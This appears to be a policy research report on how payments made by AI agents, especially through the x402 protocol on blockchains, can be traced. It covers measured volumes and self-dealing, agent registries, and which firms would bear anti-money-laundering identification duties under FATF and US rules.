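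A leak from a crypto firm can also reveal more than a leaked bank transfer. The message links a person's name to a blockchain address and so, as Mao and colleagues point out, to a permanent public record. If Maria's exchange pools its customers' funds, its address reveals little about her. But if she withdraws money to her own wallet and the exchange's records leak, anyone can look up that wallet's past and future payments. Moving to a new address wouldn't erase the old entries.

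Researchers are working on ways for a firm to prove it has checked a customer without revealing the customer's details. This could reduce the number of copies of those details, but the receiving firm would need another way to screen the sender against sanctions lists.

Supervisors answer that the police need the information. FATF argues that blockchain records show only pseudonyms and lack context, so law enforcement must be able to get customer information from firms. It also requires firms to send Travel Rule data securely. The supervisors' reply on privacy itself is less developed. AMLP Forum's *FATF drives public private collaboration at the 2025 PSCF in Mumbai* reports that participants discussed how to balance payment transparency with data protection. They asked for better information sharing and closer alignment between privacy and anti-money-laundering rules.

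FATF's argument strongly supports the identity checks that each exchange makes on its own customers. It gives less support for copying the results to a second firm, because the police can usually ask the first firm for them. The second copy is most useful when the first firm takes a year to answer or, as in Nigeria, doesn't answer at all.

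## What can be traced when an AI agent pays today?

When the researcher's agent pays $4 from its own wallet for rainfall records, no exchange is involved, so the police can't simply ask one for the payer's name. The evidence is one public ledger entry and whatever the agent, the seller and the payment software kept.

Most public data on agent payments concern x402, because its payments usually leave an entry on a public blockchain. Coinbase introduced the protocol in May 2025, and its backers now include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google (Grigera Naón 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s for paid content. The code went largely unused because card fees made very small payments uneconomic.

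### One x402 payment, step by step

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The agent first asks the seller's server for the rainfall file, as a browser would. The server answers with code 402 and its terms, which state the blockchain, token, price and address to pay.

The agent then repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, the authorisation has six entries: the paying address, the receiving address, the amount, when it takes effect, when it expires, and a one-time code that prevents the authorisation from being reused.

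The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, along with its terms and the web address of the file. The facilitator checks that the signature is genuine and that the amount and recipient match the terms. No money has moved yet. The server then prepares the file and sends the facilitator a settlement request. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, pays the network fee and returns the transaction ID to the server, which sends the agent the file.

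The $4 goes straight from the agent's wallet to the seller's. The facilitator never holds it and can't change the amount or the recipient that the agent signed for.

| Where the record is | What it can contain | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, or the company that runs it | The researcher's instructions, the sellers compared, the terms and the authorisation | The seller's legal identity |
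| The seller's server | The request, the internet address it came from, the file delivered and the transaction ID | The researcher's name |
| The facilitator | The authorisation, the terms, the file's web address and the result | The researcher's name and the agent's internet address |
| The blockchain | Both addresses, the amount, the time, the one-time code and the facilitator's address | The file, the agent and the researcher |

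No step requires anyone's name. Only the blockchain entry is public and permanent, while the other records exist only if someone chose to keep them. The facilitator doesn't have the agent's internet address because it deals with the seller's server, not the agent.

Deliveries and ledger entries don't always match. An early version of Coinbase's software kit for sellers released the goods after the facilitator's check, without waiting for settlement. If settlement failed, the buyer had the goods and the blockchain showed no payment. Wang and colleagues also found a facilitator that accepted the same authorisation in many simultaneous requests, so a buyer could receive several deliveries for one payment. They tested this only against their own accounts. On Base, 57 senders accounted for more than a million failed settlements in which the authorisation had already been used or cancelled. That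 looks like automated reuse, although harmless retries could explain it.

If the agent pays by card instead, the issuing bank knows who the researcher is, and the seller's bank knows who the seller is. The issuing bank approves the payment before the seller delivers, and the researcher can dispute it afterwards, whereas an x402 payment is effectively final. In *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe how Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card credential with limits on its use, so the payment still goes through the card network's approval process. The card record can't show whether the researcher wanted this particular purchase, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that it isn't obvious who should be responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. Cards are also too expensive for the smallest purchases. At the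 payment company Stripe's standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fee on the $4 file would be about 42 cents, and the fee on a five-cent purchase would be six times its price.

### How much of x402 is independent demand?

The most detailed measurement comes from *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (July 2026), in which Ling, Zhou and colleagues examined x402 on Base over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted 136,708,672 settlements (completed payments) worth $44.1 million, a mean of about 32 cents. Using a looser definition, they found another 49.5 million worth $9 million on a second blockchain, Solana.

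They first had to decide which transfers were x402 payments, because the web exchange that identifies them is not recorded on the blockchain. They counted a transfer of USDC, the dollar stablecoin issued by Circle, if it used the same kind of signed authorisation as x402 and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. The first condition alone would have given a total of $772 million, including transfers made by other software that uses these authorisations.

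Separating purchases from transfers among an operator's own wallets was harder. Investigators of fake trading usually look for payments that are automated, frequent, identical in size and made from wallets with a common source of funds. Honest agents can produce all of these patterns. An agent that calls a data service a thousand times at a tenth of a cent per call makes a thousand identical payments, and a company that manages agents for its customers may fund all their wallets from one account.

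Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's group of wallets. They graphed x402 payments, the money that first funded the paying wallets, and the money that receiving addresses later sent on. They grouped wallets that shared a specialised funder or whose addresses ended in the same unlikely string of characters, but did not count a shared exchange as a link, because exchanges fund thousands of unrelated people.

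| Class | What the ledger shows | Share of settlements | Share of value | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer and payee are one wallet, or all the money stays in a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal | Both wallets belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside any group identified for the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% | 63 cents |

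Nearly all of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. Most of the rest came from four groups of wallets that moved $779,489 only among their own members.

The largest internal group belonged to an operator called lnpay. One funder had sent $40 or $50 to each of lnpay's 337 paying wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the funder. The study did not classify the payments as fictitious because the remaining $6,917 left the group.

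Operators have a reason to do this because public rankings order services by number of payments, and the facilitator usually pays the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million settlements totaled about $355,583, or about a quarter of a cent each. Daily volume fell sharply when Coinbase's facilitator began charging on 1 January 2026, although some big operators were winding down at about the same time.

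#### The range for genuine purchases

The study estimates independent demand at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to sellers listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure counts every payment that the ledger doesn't prove fictitious, including the internal payments, because some of those may have real customers behind them. Without the internal payments, the maximum is $12.8 million.

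Both ends of this range are somewhat uncertain. The lower figure leaves out honest sellers who aren't in the catalogue, but it may include an operator who paid its own listed service from separately funded wallets. The upper figure covers only the facilitators on the list.

The internal class depends on how well the study grouped the wallets. If only groups with at least two independent signs of a link are counted, the fictitious and internal classes make up 72.38% of settlements, compared with 84.98% on the main measure. Without lnpay, the largest group, the main measure falls to 61.90%. Ling and colleagues also trained models on 438 payers that seven people had labelled by hand, and the models flagged 87.82% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. This evidence is much weaker, because the labellers may have shared the same mistaken idea of what a genuine agent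 looks like.

### Why the ledger cannot identify an agent

A signature shows that something with access to the key approved the payment. The researcher could have clicked a button, a script could have run on a timer, or an AI model could have chosen the seller after comparing several. All three would produce the same six entries and the same kind of ledger record.

The timing of payments can suggest something about the demand behind them, though it is weak evidence of whether AI was involved. Payers of catalogued services were much more active at some hours of the day than at others, while the operators' wallets paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. But an agent that works while its user is awake will keep human hours, and one that monitors prices all night will look like a script.

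Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, tried to bound the share of payments that agents make. He started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. Removing self-payments, sellers with fewer than ten buyers, and bulk flows from one or two payers left $25.6 million. His looser test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. His stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller.

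The tests put agents' share of the remaining $25.6 million at between 0.6% and 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The researcher's agent would fail both tests because it made only one payment, of $4. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that always uses the same service would look like a script. A script could also pass as an agent if it bought from several services at different prices.

On the ledger, it is also hard to distinguish a custodial platform, which holds wallets for its customers, from a ring of wallets that trades with itself. Suppose a company runs agents for 300 customers, fills their wallets from one account and sells them data through a single address. It then moves its revenue back to the first account. Someone using a ring of wallets to climb a ranking would make the same transfers. This is why Ling and colleagues describe payments within linked groups as internal and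 don't call them all fake.

The difference matters to an investigator because the ring has no customers to identify. The company may have a name and a payment card for each of its 300 customers, even though the ledger shows only the company's own wallets.

### How the other counts compare

Several other measurements appeared in 2026. Visa published figures from the analytics firm Artemis in a study that Visa funded. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a count by Keyrock, a crypto trading firm. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 30 days of payments on Base in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, and Grigera Naón reports a total from Chainalysis.

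| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | Value after removing suspect activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 (published September 2026) | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa | x402, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million after adjustment | Not given | $15.0 million |
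| OpenZeppelin, citing Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | Not given |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | Not given |
| Grigera Naón, citing Chainalysis | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | 138 million | Not given | Not given |

Both Hodge and Ling's team found that about half the money or more was not ordinary commerce, although they used different rules. Hodge's screen is probably more lenient because it removes sellers with fewer than ten buyers, but would count lnpay's 337 wallets as 337 buyers.

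The counts disagree much more than the dollar figures. Artemis counted 109.6 million payments after removing the fake and test activity it could identify, while Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base. Artemis's $15.0 million falls inside their range. Visa's article also says that the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 14 cents.

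Keyrock's $73 million is hard to reconcile with Hodge's $52.7 million, which covers a longer period. Keyrock may have counted other payment systems or more facilitators. OpenZeppelin attributes the whole sum to AI agents, but none of the studies that examined who or what was making the payments would support that.

Sources agree more on how concentrated the spending is among a few payers. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that about 4,000 wallets made roughly 90% of the spending in the Visa and Artemis analysis. Hodge and Keyrock both report that nearly all the money moves in USDC (99.6% and 98.6%), so one company, its issuer Circle, could freeze almost any of it.

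#### Volumes since June 2026

Payments had become more frequent and much smaller by the summer. Jin and colleagues counted an average of 388,051 settlements a day on Base in the 30 days to 3 August, up from about 145,500 a day in the first half of the year. The mean payment was 5.5 cents, for a total of about $21,300 a day.

They describe this as an active market with 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. Their checks confirm that each transfer took place, but they don't describe a filter for operators who pay themselves. They count any address that received a payment as a "seller", whereas Ling and colleagues could trace Coinbase's whole catalogue to only 811 receiving addresses on Base. Ling and colleagues also found that a single payer-payee pair had added about 395,000 settlements a day from 9 June. If that pair continued into July, it could account for most of the summer's volume.

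Chainalysis's total for the third quarter, 138 million settlements, is also lower than the combined count from the other two studies. Their 136.7 million settlements up to 23 June and 11.6 million up to 3 August add up to more than 148 million. Chainalysis must have used a narrower definition or an earlier cut-off.

Chainalysis also found that the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025, and that about 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work. That is plausible, but an operator running a group of wallets would also refill them.

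Less data is available for October. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), from an anonymous tracking site, ties $32,900 to catalogued sellers on Base in the 30 days to 12 October. The lower figure from Ling and colleagues is about $20,100 per 30 days, so identifiable sales may have grown, although the two methods differ. Payments are also spreading to other blockchains. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger*, reports eight million x402 payments in a month on the XRP Ledger, which none of the studies in the table appears to cover in detail.

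Hodge estimates that the payers he considers agents moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, and that the number of these payers peaked mid-year and then fell. Agents may be making many more payments through cards or other channels, where outsiders can't count them.

### What the ERC-8004 registry adds

A public register of agents could help trace payments if it linked wallets to the people responsible for them. ERC-8004 is a standard for such registers on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Anyone can add an agent, and its entry can link to a file describing what the agent does and where to reach it. Separate registers are meant to hold clients' ratings and independent checks of the agent's work.

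The number of entries has grown quickly, but most describe nothing that works. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*.

| Blockchain | Entries | Entries with a valid file | Entries with a valid file and a working service | Reviewers who appear to be fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29.3% | 3% | 73.5% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 83.3% | 4% | 59.2% |
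| Base | 50,985 | 26.9% | 15% | 90.6% |

Of about 173,000 entries, roughly 12,000 (7%) led to a working service. The reviewers in the last column show signs of coordination, as they would if one operator used many wallets to rate agents. A fake rating cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. When Xiong and colleagues removed the suspect reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid rating left.

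Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 entries on 26 blockchains as of 3 August. Their figures for Ethereum (29,172) and Base (40,591) are lower than those for May, even though the totals should grow over time. The two teams must have counted differently, perhaps because Jin's team used totals from a public registry service and Xiong's team read the blockchain events directly. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a small live tracker, showed about 1.68 million registrations in late October, 12% of which had a readable description.

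The studies nevertheless agree that registrations don't reliably show how many agents are working. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found the register for independent checks almost empty, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed launch of that register on the three blockchains they studied.

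Some entries belong to active software. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to agents that offered tools to other agents, and 445 of the wallets had sent at least one successful transaction in 2026. But an entry lists an owner's address rather than a person, and Hodge notes that nobody verifies ownership claims. ASPERN could match only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses (1.5%) to a named agent. Stronger proofs of identity are possible, but these entries don't include them.

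### Tracing the $4 payment

Suppose an investigator starts with the ledger entry for the rainfall file and wants to answer the four questions from the start of this report.

An investigator can easily find the account that paid by checking which wallet signed the authorisation, in this case the researcher's. The transaction's sender is the facilitator's address, because the facilitator submitted the transaction.

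To find out who controls that wallet, the investigator can check where its money came from. If the researcher bought $20 of USDC at an exchange and withdrew it to the wallet, the exchange knows who she is. The same approach could work on the three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times, because their first funds came from the exchanges Binance and Gate. If a company runs the agent and fills its wallet, the money traces back to the company, which would then have to identify the customer the wallet served.

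Finding out whether she authorised the purchase depends on the agent's logs, if anyone kept them, because the signature covers the transfer but not her instructions. A signed mandate could record her $20 limit, but the basic x402 sequence doesn't require one.

The seller and the facilitator know what the payment was for, since both received the file's web address. But the agent's signature doesn't cover the web address, so the signature can't prove that the agent ordered this particular file. An investigator could also look up the receiving address in Coinbase's catalogue, but many products may share one address. Two addresses account for 77% of the catalogue's Base listings, and one of them has 10,035 listings. Hodge found that much of the spending on AI services in mid-2026 went through a payment router. For those payments, the ledger may show the router instead of the seller.

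An investigator may never ask about a single $4 payment, because nothing about it attracts attention. At the mean payment of 32 cents, a wallet would have to make more than 9,000 payments to move $3,000, the US threshold for the Travel Rule. Hodge points out that agents' payments fall below almost every limit on value but exceed almost every limit on number, so monitoring designed for human customers will tend either to miss them or to flag too many.

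### A few facilitators see most payments

An investigator who has no name to start from might begin with the facilitators, because only a few are large. Coinbase submitted 63.5% of the settlements that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, and the three largest facilitators submitted 89%. On Solana, the facilitator Dexter handled 67.7%. Wang and colleagues found that 93% of 53,576 seller addresses had used only one facilitator up to December 2025, so an investigator who knows the seller usually needs to ask only one company.

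Coinbase's share may have fallen since then. x402intel cites a third-party snapshot for October 2026 that puts its share at 47.1% of facilitators' volume by value, compared with about 63% in the earlier study, though the two figures come from different methods.

Facilitators could provide the web address of each purchase, which the blockchain doesn't record. By combining payments to many sellers, a large facilitator could also see that one wallet had bought stolen passwords from one site and rainfall records from another. It still wouldn't have the wallet owner's name, because its direct relationship is with the seller and it needs only a valid signature, whereas an exchange has checked its customer's documents.

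Facilitators' records can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of the x402 transactions they observed, and every one broke at least one of their security rules. An attacker could trick one of the largest into submitting a transaction of the attacker's choice from the facilitator's own wallet, and the facilitator's system could report a transaction that had gone through as a failure. The ledger would then show the facilitator as the source of a theft that its own records listed as a failed payment. The company acknowledged the flaw and was working on a fix.

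Sellers also do not have to use a large facilitator, since the protocol is open and they can run their own. An operator who did this to avoid leaving records with Coinbase would probably be missing from the statistics too, because most of these studies identify x402 payments by looking for known facilitators.

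## Who would have to identify the parties to an agent's payment?

A facilitator such as Coinbase can see that a wallet bought a rainfall file, but it doesn't know who owns the wallet, and no law clearly requires it to find out. Anti-money-laundering law puts that duty on financial firms, so who must identify the parties to an agent's payment depends on whether such a firm takes part and what it does.

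### Where a payment chain begins

FATF rewrote Recommendation 16 in June 2025 partly because it had become hard to tell which firm was responsible for a payment. Under the revised text, the payment chain starts with the institution that receives the customer's instruction and ends with the one that services the recipient's account or pays out the cash. The first institution, which FATF calls the ordering institution, must collect the required details and send them on.

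The revision, due by the end of 2030, applies to crypto firms only indirectly, through Recommendation 15, as Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025) explains. In June 2026, FATF (2026) invited comments on guidance for carrying out the revision, and the consultation closed on 21 August.

Several non-binding passages of FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* are relevant to agents. Under one, if a customer authorises a third party to pass an instruction to her bank, the instruction still counts as hers and the bank is still the ordering institution. FATF wrote this mainly for direct debits, where the recipient's bank asks the payer's bank for the money, but it could also cover the researcher's agent. However, a customer who signs a direct debit knows whom she is paying, whereas the researcher only set a task and a limit of $20. FATF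 doesn't explain how specific an authorisation has to be.

Another passage distinguishes two kinds of digital wallet provider. A provider that only passes the customer's order to her bank is a technical service provider, and the bank is the ordering institution. A provider that receives the order and carries it out is itself the ordering institution, even if it draws the money from an account elsewhere. A company that runs shopping agents could fit either description, because its software may choose the seller and the price, which is more than passing on an order, but then ask a bank to make the payment.

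The draft doesn't mention AI agents. Most of the "agents" in it are shops that handle cash for money-transfer and mobile-money firms. AI comes up only as a tool for sorting out addresses and in a reference to AI laws that may apply to monitoring systems. But FATF tells countries to judge new kinds of payment business by what they do, so a regulator could apply the standard to AI agent companies without a new text.

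### One purchase, four arrangements

The researcher's agent can pay the $4 in several ways, and each one puts different firms in the chain.

| How the agent pays | Who must identify the researcher | Who must identify the seller | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| By card | The card issuer | The firm that signed the seller up to accept cards | Who counts as the cardholder when a company's agents share a card |
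| From a custodial wallet at a crypto firm | The crypto firm | The seller's crypto firm, if the seller uses one | How the agent's side obtains the seller's name |
| From an unhosted wallet, through a facilitator | Nobody, unless a company holds the key | Nobody, on the usual reading | Whether the facilitator counts as a crypto firm |
| Directly between two unhosted wallets | Nobody | Nobody | How far the stablecoin issuer's duties extend |

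#### Card

Card purchases are subject to lighter rules, whatever the amount and "regardless of the initiation method". An agent's purchase should therefore qualify for them, provided that the seller has been through the checks for accepting cards. Only the card number has to be sent with the payment, but the institutions involved must be able to give the name and location of the card issuer and of the acquirer, the firm that handles the seller's card payments. Police who start with the seller can ask the acquirer which firm issued the card, and then ask that firm for the cardholder's name.

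A substitute number, such as the agent credentials that Mastercard issues, is acceptable if the issuer or acquirer can trace it to the real card. Prepaid cards are harder to trace to a person, because issuers sometimes don't check who holds them and a buyer can give one to somebody else. A company that put all its agents on one corporate card would cause a similar problem, because the issuer would know the company but not the researcher.

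Agent users could also easily make payments that fall outside the lighter regime. If the researcher uses her card to load $20 into a wallet that can pay anybody, FATF does not count the top-up as a purchase, so the ordinary rules apply to it.

#### Custodial wallet

With a custodial wallet, a crypto firm holds the researcher's tokens and has checked her identity. FATF's minimum standard requires both parties' names, even for a $4 transfer. FATF also treats every crypto transfer as cross-border, so firms can't use the shorter domestic format, which needs only the sender's account number or a reference. But an x402 seller's payment terms include an address and no name. In countries that follow FATF's minimum, the firm would have to get the seller's name from the agent, which doesn't have it, or decline the purchase.

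If a company runs agents for 300 customers from its own account at a crypto firm, the crypto firm's customer is the company. Banks are already arguing with FATF over a similar case. A bank may give a corporate customer many virtual account numbers that all lead to one real account, and the customer then hands them out to its own clients. FATF suggests that the bank identify the user of each number. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, doesn't want its members to have to verify people who aren't their customers. In its *Wolfsberg Response to FATF R.16 Consultation* (2026), it asks for a footnote limiting the requirement to collecting users' details from the corporate customer. Whichever version FATF adopts would be a natural model for companies that run agents from a shared wallet.

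#### Unhosted wallet with a facilitator

Whether a wallet is unhosted depends on who holds the agent's key. FATF's definition of a crypto firm includes a business that safeguards "instruments enabling control over virtual assets" for others, and a secret key is such an instrument. If the company behind the agent stores the key and can sign without the researcher, it probably counts as a crypto firm and has to identify her. If she alone holds the key, nobody on her side of the payment has that duty. It is unclear what applies when she and the company each hold part of the key, or when the agent uses the key by itself on a rented server.

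It is also debatable whether facilitators are covered. FATF treats a business that actively facilitates a transfer as conducting it, and a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the fee. But it never holds the money and can't redirect it. FATF's exclusion for businesses that only provide messaging or other support to financial institutions doesn't quite fit either, because a facilitator's customers are sellers. Facilitators are less likely to be covered in the US, where interpretations have focused on whether a business accepts and passes on other people's money.

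#### Two unhosted wallets

A seller can also submit the signed authorisation directly, or the agent can send the tokens itself. No firm then acts as an intermediary between the two wallets. FATF standards generally don't apply to a blockchain's operators unless they also provide crypto services, so nobody has to record either party's name. The only company involved is the stablecoin issuer, which can freeze the tokens but may not know who either party is.

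### Candidates for the duty

Lawmakers who wanted to close these gaps could choose among six parties, each of which knows something different.

The **principal** is the most obvious candidate because the person who deploys an agent already answers for what it buys, but that is different from checking identities. Regulators make firms check identities because a criminal won't report himself, and the researcher has no practical way to verify a foreign seller's documents. A law could require her to attach her own name to the agent, but the name would be reliable only if another party had checked it.

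The **developer** is one candidate, because developers decide what an agent records and can build in spending limits. A developer that runs the agent as a service can also suspend users. But one who only publishes code may never learn who uses it, and anyone could remove an identity check from an open-source agent. A duty to identify the parties would be much easier to enforce on companies that operate agents than on everyone who writes them.

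A **wallet provider** that holds the keys is in the best position to identify the parties, because it knows its customer and can stop a payment. Existing rules for crypto firms largely cover it. A provider that only supplies software can do neither, and FATF's standards generally leave it out. Legislators could still require wallet apps to check identities at installation, but free software can generate a working key in a moment, so the people the rule was meant for would probably use that instead.

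**Facilitators** are few, they see the web address of each purchase, and they can decline to submit a payment, but their customer is the seller. In the card industry, businesses called payment facilitators sign up small sellers on an acquirer's behalf. Where such a business has the direct relationship with the seller, FATF places the duty on it and expects it to hold the seller's full details. Identifying sellers would be a similar job for x402 facilitators. Identifying payers would mean contacting a stranger over a 32-cent payment, and sellers who disliked the delay could run their own facilitator.

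The **stablecoin issuer** is best placed to monitor payments, since Circle could watch or block almost every x402 payment. But to identify every holder, it would have to limit the token to approved wallets, and people who objected could switch to another token.

Finally, the **merchant** takes part in every sale, knows what it sold and could ask buyers to log in, as sellers often do voluntarily. A legal duty to identify buyers would give thousands of small sellers their customers' identity data, and a fraudster could open a shop just to collect it. The merchant may also be the suspect, as with the site selling stolen passwords.

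Firms could divide the work as they do in the card system. In a typical card payment, one firm identifies the buyer, another identifies the seller, and the network can connect the two when an investigator asks. For agent payments, the company that holds the key or operates the agent could identify the payer, and the facilitator could identify the seller. This seems the most workable option because each firm would check only its own customers. It would still miss a researcher who holds her own key and a seller who runs its own facilitator, and a criminal could use either arrangement.

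### Who controls it? The precedent of decentralised finance

Regulators have faced a similar problem with decentralised finance (DeFi), which covers trading, lending and other financial services that run on smart contracts instead of through a bank or exchange. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) describes an approach in which regulators look for a person with "control or sufficient influence" over the service, rather than regulate the software. It sorts services into three categories. The last column of the table applies these categories to agents, which FATF doesn't do.

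| FATF's category | Do the standards apply? | A comparable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody identifiable controls the service | Yes | A company operates the agent and holds its key |
| Somebody controls it, but the authorities can't readily identify them | Yes, but in practice countries treat it as unregulated if they can't enforce the rules | An anonymous operator runs the agent from a rented server |
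| Nobody controls it | No | A program that nobody can change or stop spends its own funds |

FATF's signs of control include the power to upgrade the software or shut it down, set fees and cast a large share of the votes, according to PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* (2026). The equivalents for an agent would be the power to change its instructions, raise its spending limit, stop it or take a cut of its payments. A company running the researcher's agent may have several of these powers even when she holds the key. FATF hasn't said whether control over an agent's decisions would be enough without control over its money.

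FATF does draw a helpful line for DeFi services that combine offers from several sources. A site that only compares prices may fall outside the standards, while one that routes orders or carries out trades may fall inside them. A survey of agent payment security by Mao and colleagues distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only gives advice to one that manages money without a human checking each payment. By analogy with FATF's line, a company whose agent only recommends a dataset would have no duty to identify anyone, but that duty could begin once the agent can pay.

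DeFi is a discouraging precedent for applying such a test. FATF's 2021 guidance already covered anyone who controls a DeFi service. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's 2026 survey, 26 had assessed the risks of DeFi, and 132 had not identified any DeFi service in their territory that qualified for regulation. Four had introduced licensing or registration requirements for these services, and two of those four had licensed or registered one. By comparison, 76 of 130 countries had licensed or registered an ordinary crypto firm. The value deposited in DeFi rose by about 85% over the three years to May 2026, to $86.6 billion.

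Some small countries may have no DeFi service to regulate, but FATF attributes the low numbers mainly to the difficulty of identifying these services. They operate in many countries at once, often without a legal form or a home country. Some falsely claim to be decentralised, and supervisors lack the expertise to check. Consumer agent services should be easier to find, because many belong to companies with names, offices and paying subscribers. The hidden operator in the second category is harder to find, and agents make that role easier, since one person can run hundreds of them from rented servers.

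When nobody can find the controller of a service, FATF says the regulated firms that deal with it have to assess the risk, and may have to check the users behind it or monitor transactions as they happen. In the researcher's case, that firm would be the exchange that sold her the stablecoins. FATF warns that checks at such firms are less useful when people can spend crypto without converting it to ordinary money, as an agent would if it earned stablecoins from one wallet and paid them to another.

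### The United States turns from wallets to issuers

US regulators have recently moved away from making firms collect details of unhosted wallets. On 5 October 2026, FinCEN withdrew a 2020 proposal that would have made banks and crypto firms keep records, verify identities and file reports on certain transfers involving these wallets. It also withdrew a proposal to impose special measures on mixers. FinCEN said it had considered the comments it received, and cited deregulation and the aim of making crypto rules "fit-for-purpose". The government had already listed the wallet proposal as withdrawn in 2024, so the October notice was a smaller change than it appeared.

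Neither proposal would have done much to identify the parties to the researcher's purchase. The wallet proposal covered transfers between a regulated firm's customer and an unhosted wallet, and would have required reports starting at $10,000. It would have applied to a large withdrawal into an agent's wallet, but not to what the agent spent afterwards.

The duties of stablecoin issuers are growing. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law, requires regulators to treat licensed issuers of payment stablecoins as financial institutions. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) is a proposal by FinCEN and OFAC (the Treasury office that administers sanctions) to carry this out. Issuers would need a programme against money laundering, would have to report suspicious activity, and would need the technical means to block, freeze and reject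 transactions that break the law. An issuer could sell tokens only if it could obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy them.

The proposal leaves customer identification to a separate rule, which has to settle the question of the unknown holder. Regulators distinguish the primary market, where people deal with the issuer, from the secondary market, where tokens pass among everyone else. Some commenters on an earlier Treasury notice, which drew about 450 comments, argued that the two markets should carry different obligations.

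By August, regulators wanted secondary-market firms with customer relationships brought explicitly into the identification rules, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026). A holder who redeems tokens directly with the issuer could also become its customer at that moment. Under such rules, an exchange would know who the researcher was when she bought her $20 of stablecoins, and Circle might learn who the seller was if the seller redeemed them. In between, the tokens could pass through any number of agents' wallets without anyone having to identify the holder.

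Congress has begun to ask about agents specifically. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, Circle's Heath Tarbert said that AI agents need programmable payment systems that work around the clock. *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that members pressed the company on what identity controls are needed when software starts a transaction. A hearing creates no duties, but members put the question to an issuer, which fits the direction of the rulemaking.

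### Payments too small to count

Even where a firm clearly has a duty, agent payments are often too small to trigger it in full. The mean x402 payment is about 32 cents, so it takes about 3,100 payments to reach FATF's $1,000 threshold and about 9,300 to reach the US threshold of $3,000.

Some rules already address payments split to stay under a limit. FATF counts operations that appear to be linked as one when a firm decides whether an occasional customer needs an identity check. For crypto firms, the limit is 1,000 dollars or euros. EU law on bank transfers also combines small transfers that appear to be linked, and supervisors there have looked mainly for payments from the same payer to the same recipient within a short time. The US Travel Rule applies to each transfer separately, but splitting transactions to evade US recordkeeping rules is a crime. That crime depends on intent, and an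 agent that pays 32 cents per request because that is the price isn't evading the rules. FATF's draft guidance doesn't explain how to add up payments under Recommendation 16.

To add up payments, a firm has to decide which ones belong together and over what period, and the choice matters a great deal. For example, an agent might make 200 payments a day of 32 cents each, or $64 a day, spread evenly over ten wallets and 50 sellers.

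| What the firm adds up | When the total reaches $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Everything the principal spends | Day 16 |
| Each wallet's payments separately | Day 157 |
| Each seller's receipts from the principal separately | Day 782 |
| Everything the principal spends within one day | Never |

The strictest method, in the first row, works only if the firm knows that all ten wallets belong to one person. A threshold is meant to spare people from being identified until their payments become large, but here the firm has to identify them first to know when that happens. A facilitator that doesn't know its payers could at best total each wallet's spending, and an operator can get around that by opening more wallets or using several facilitators.

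The totals would also be hard to act on. Once the researcher's spending passes $1,000, the firm needs her address and date of birth, which it may already have, and the next seller's name, country and town. The sellers who received the first 3,100 payments would already have been paid, with less information on record.

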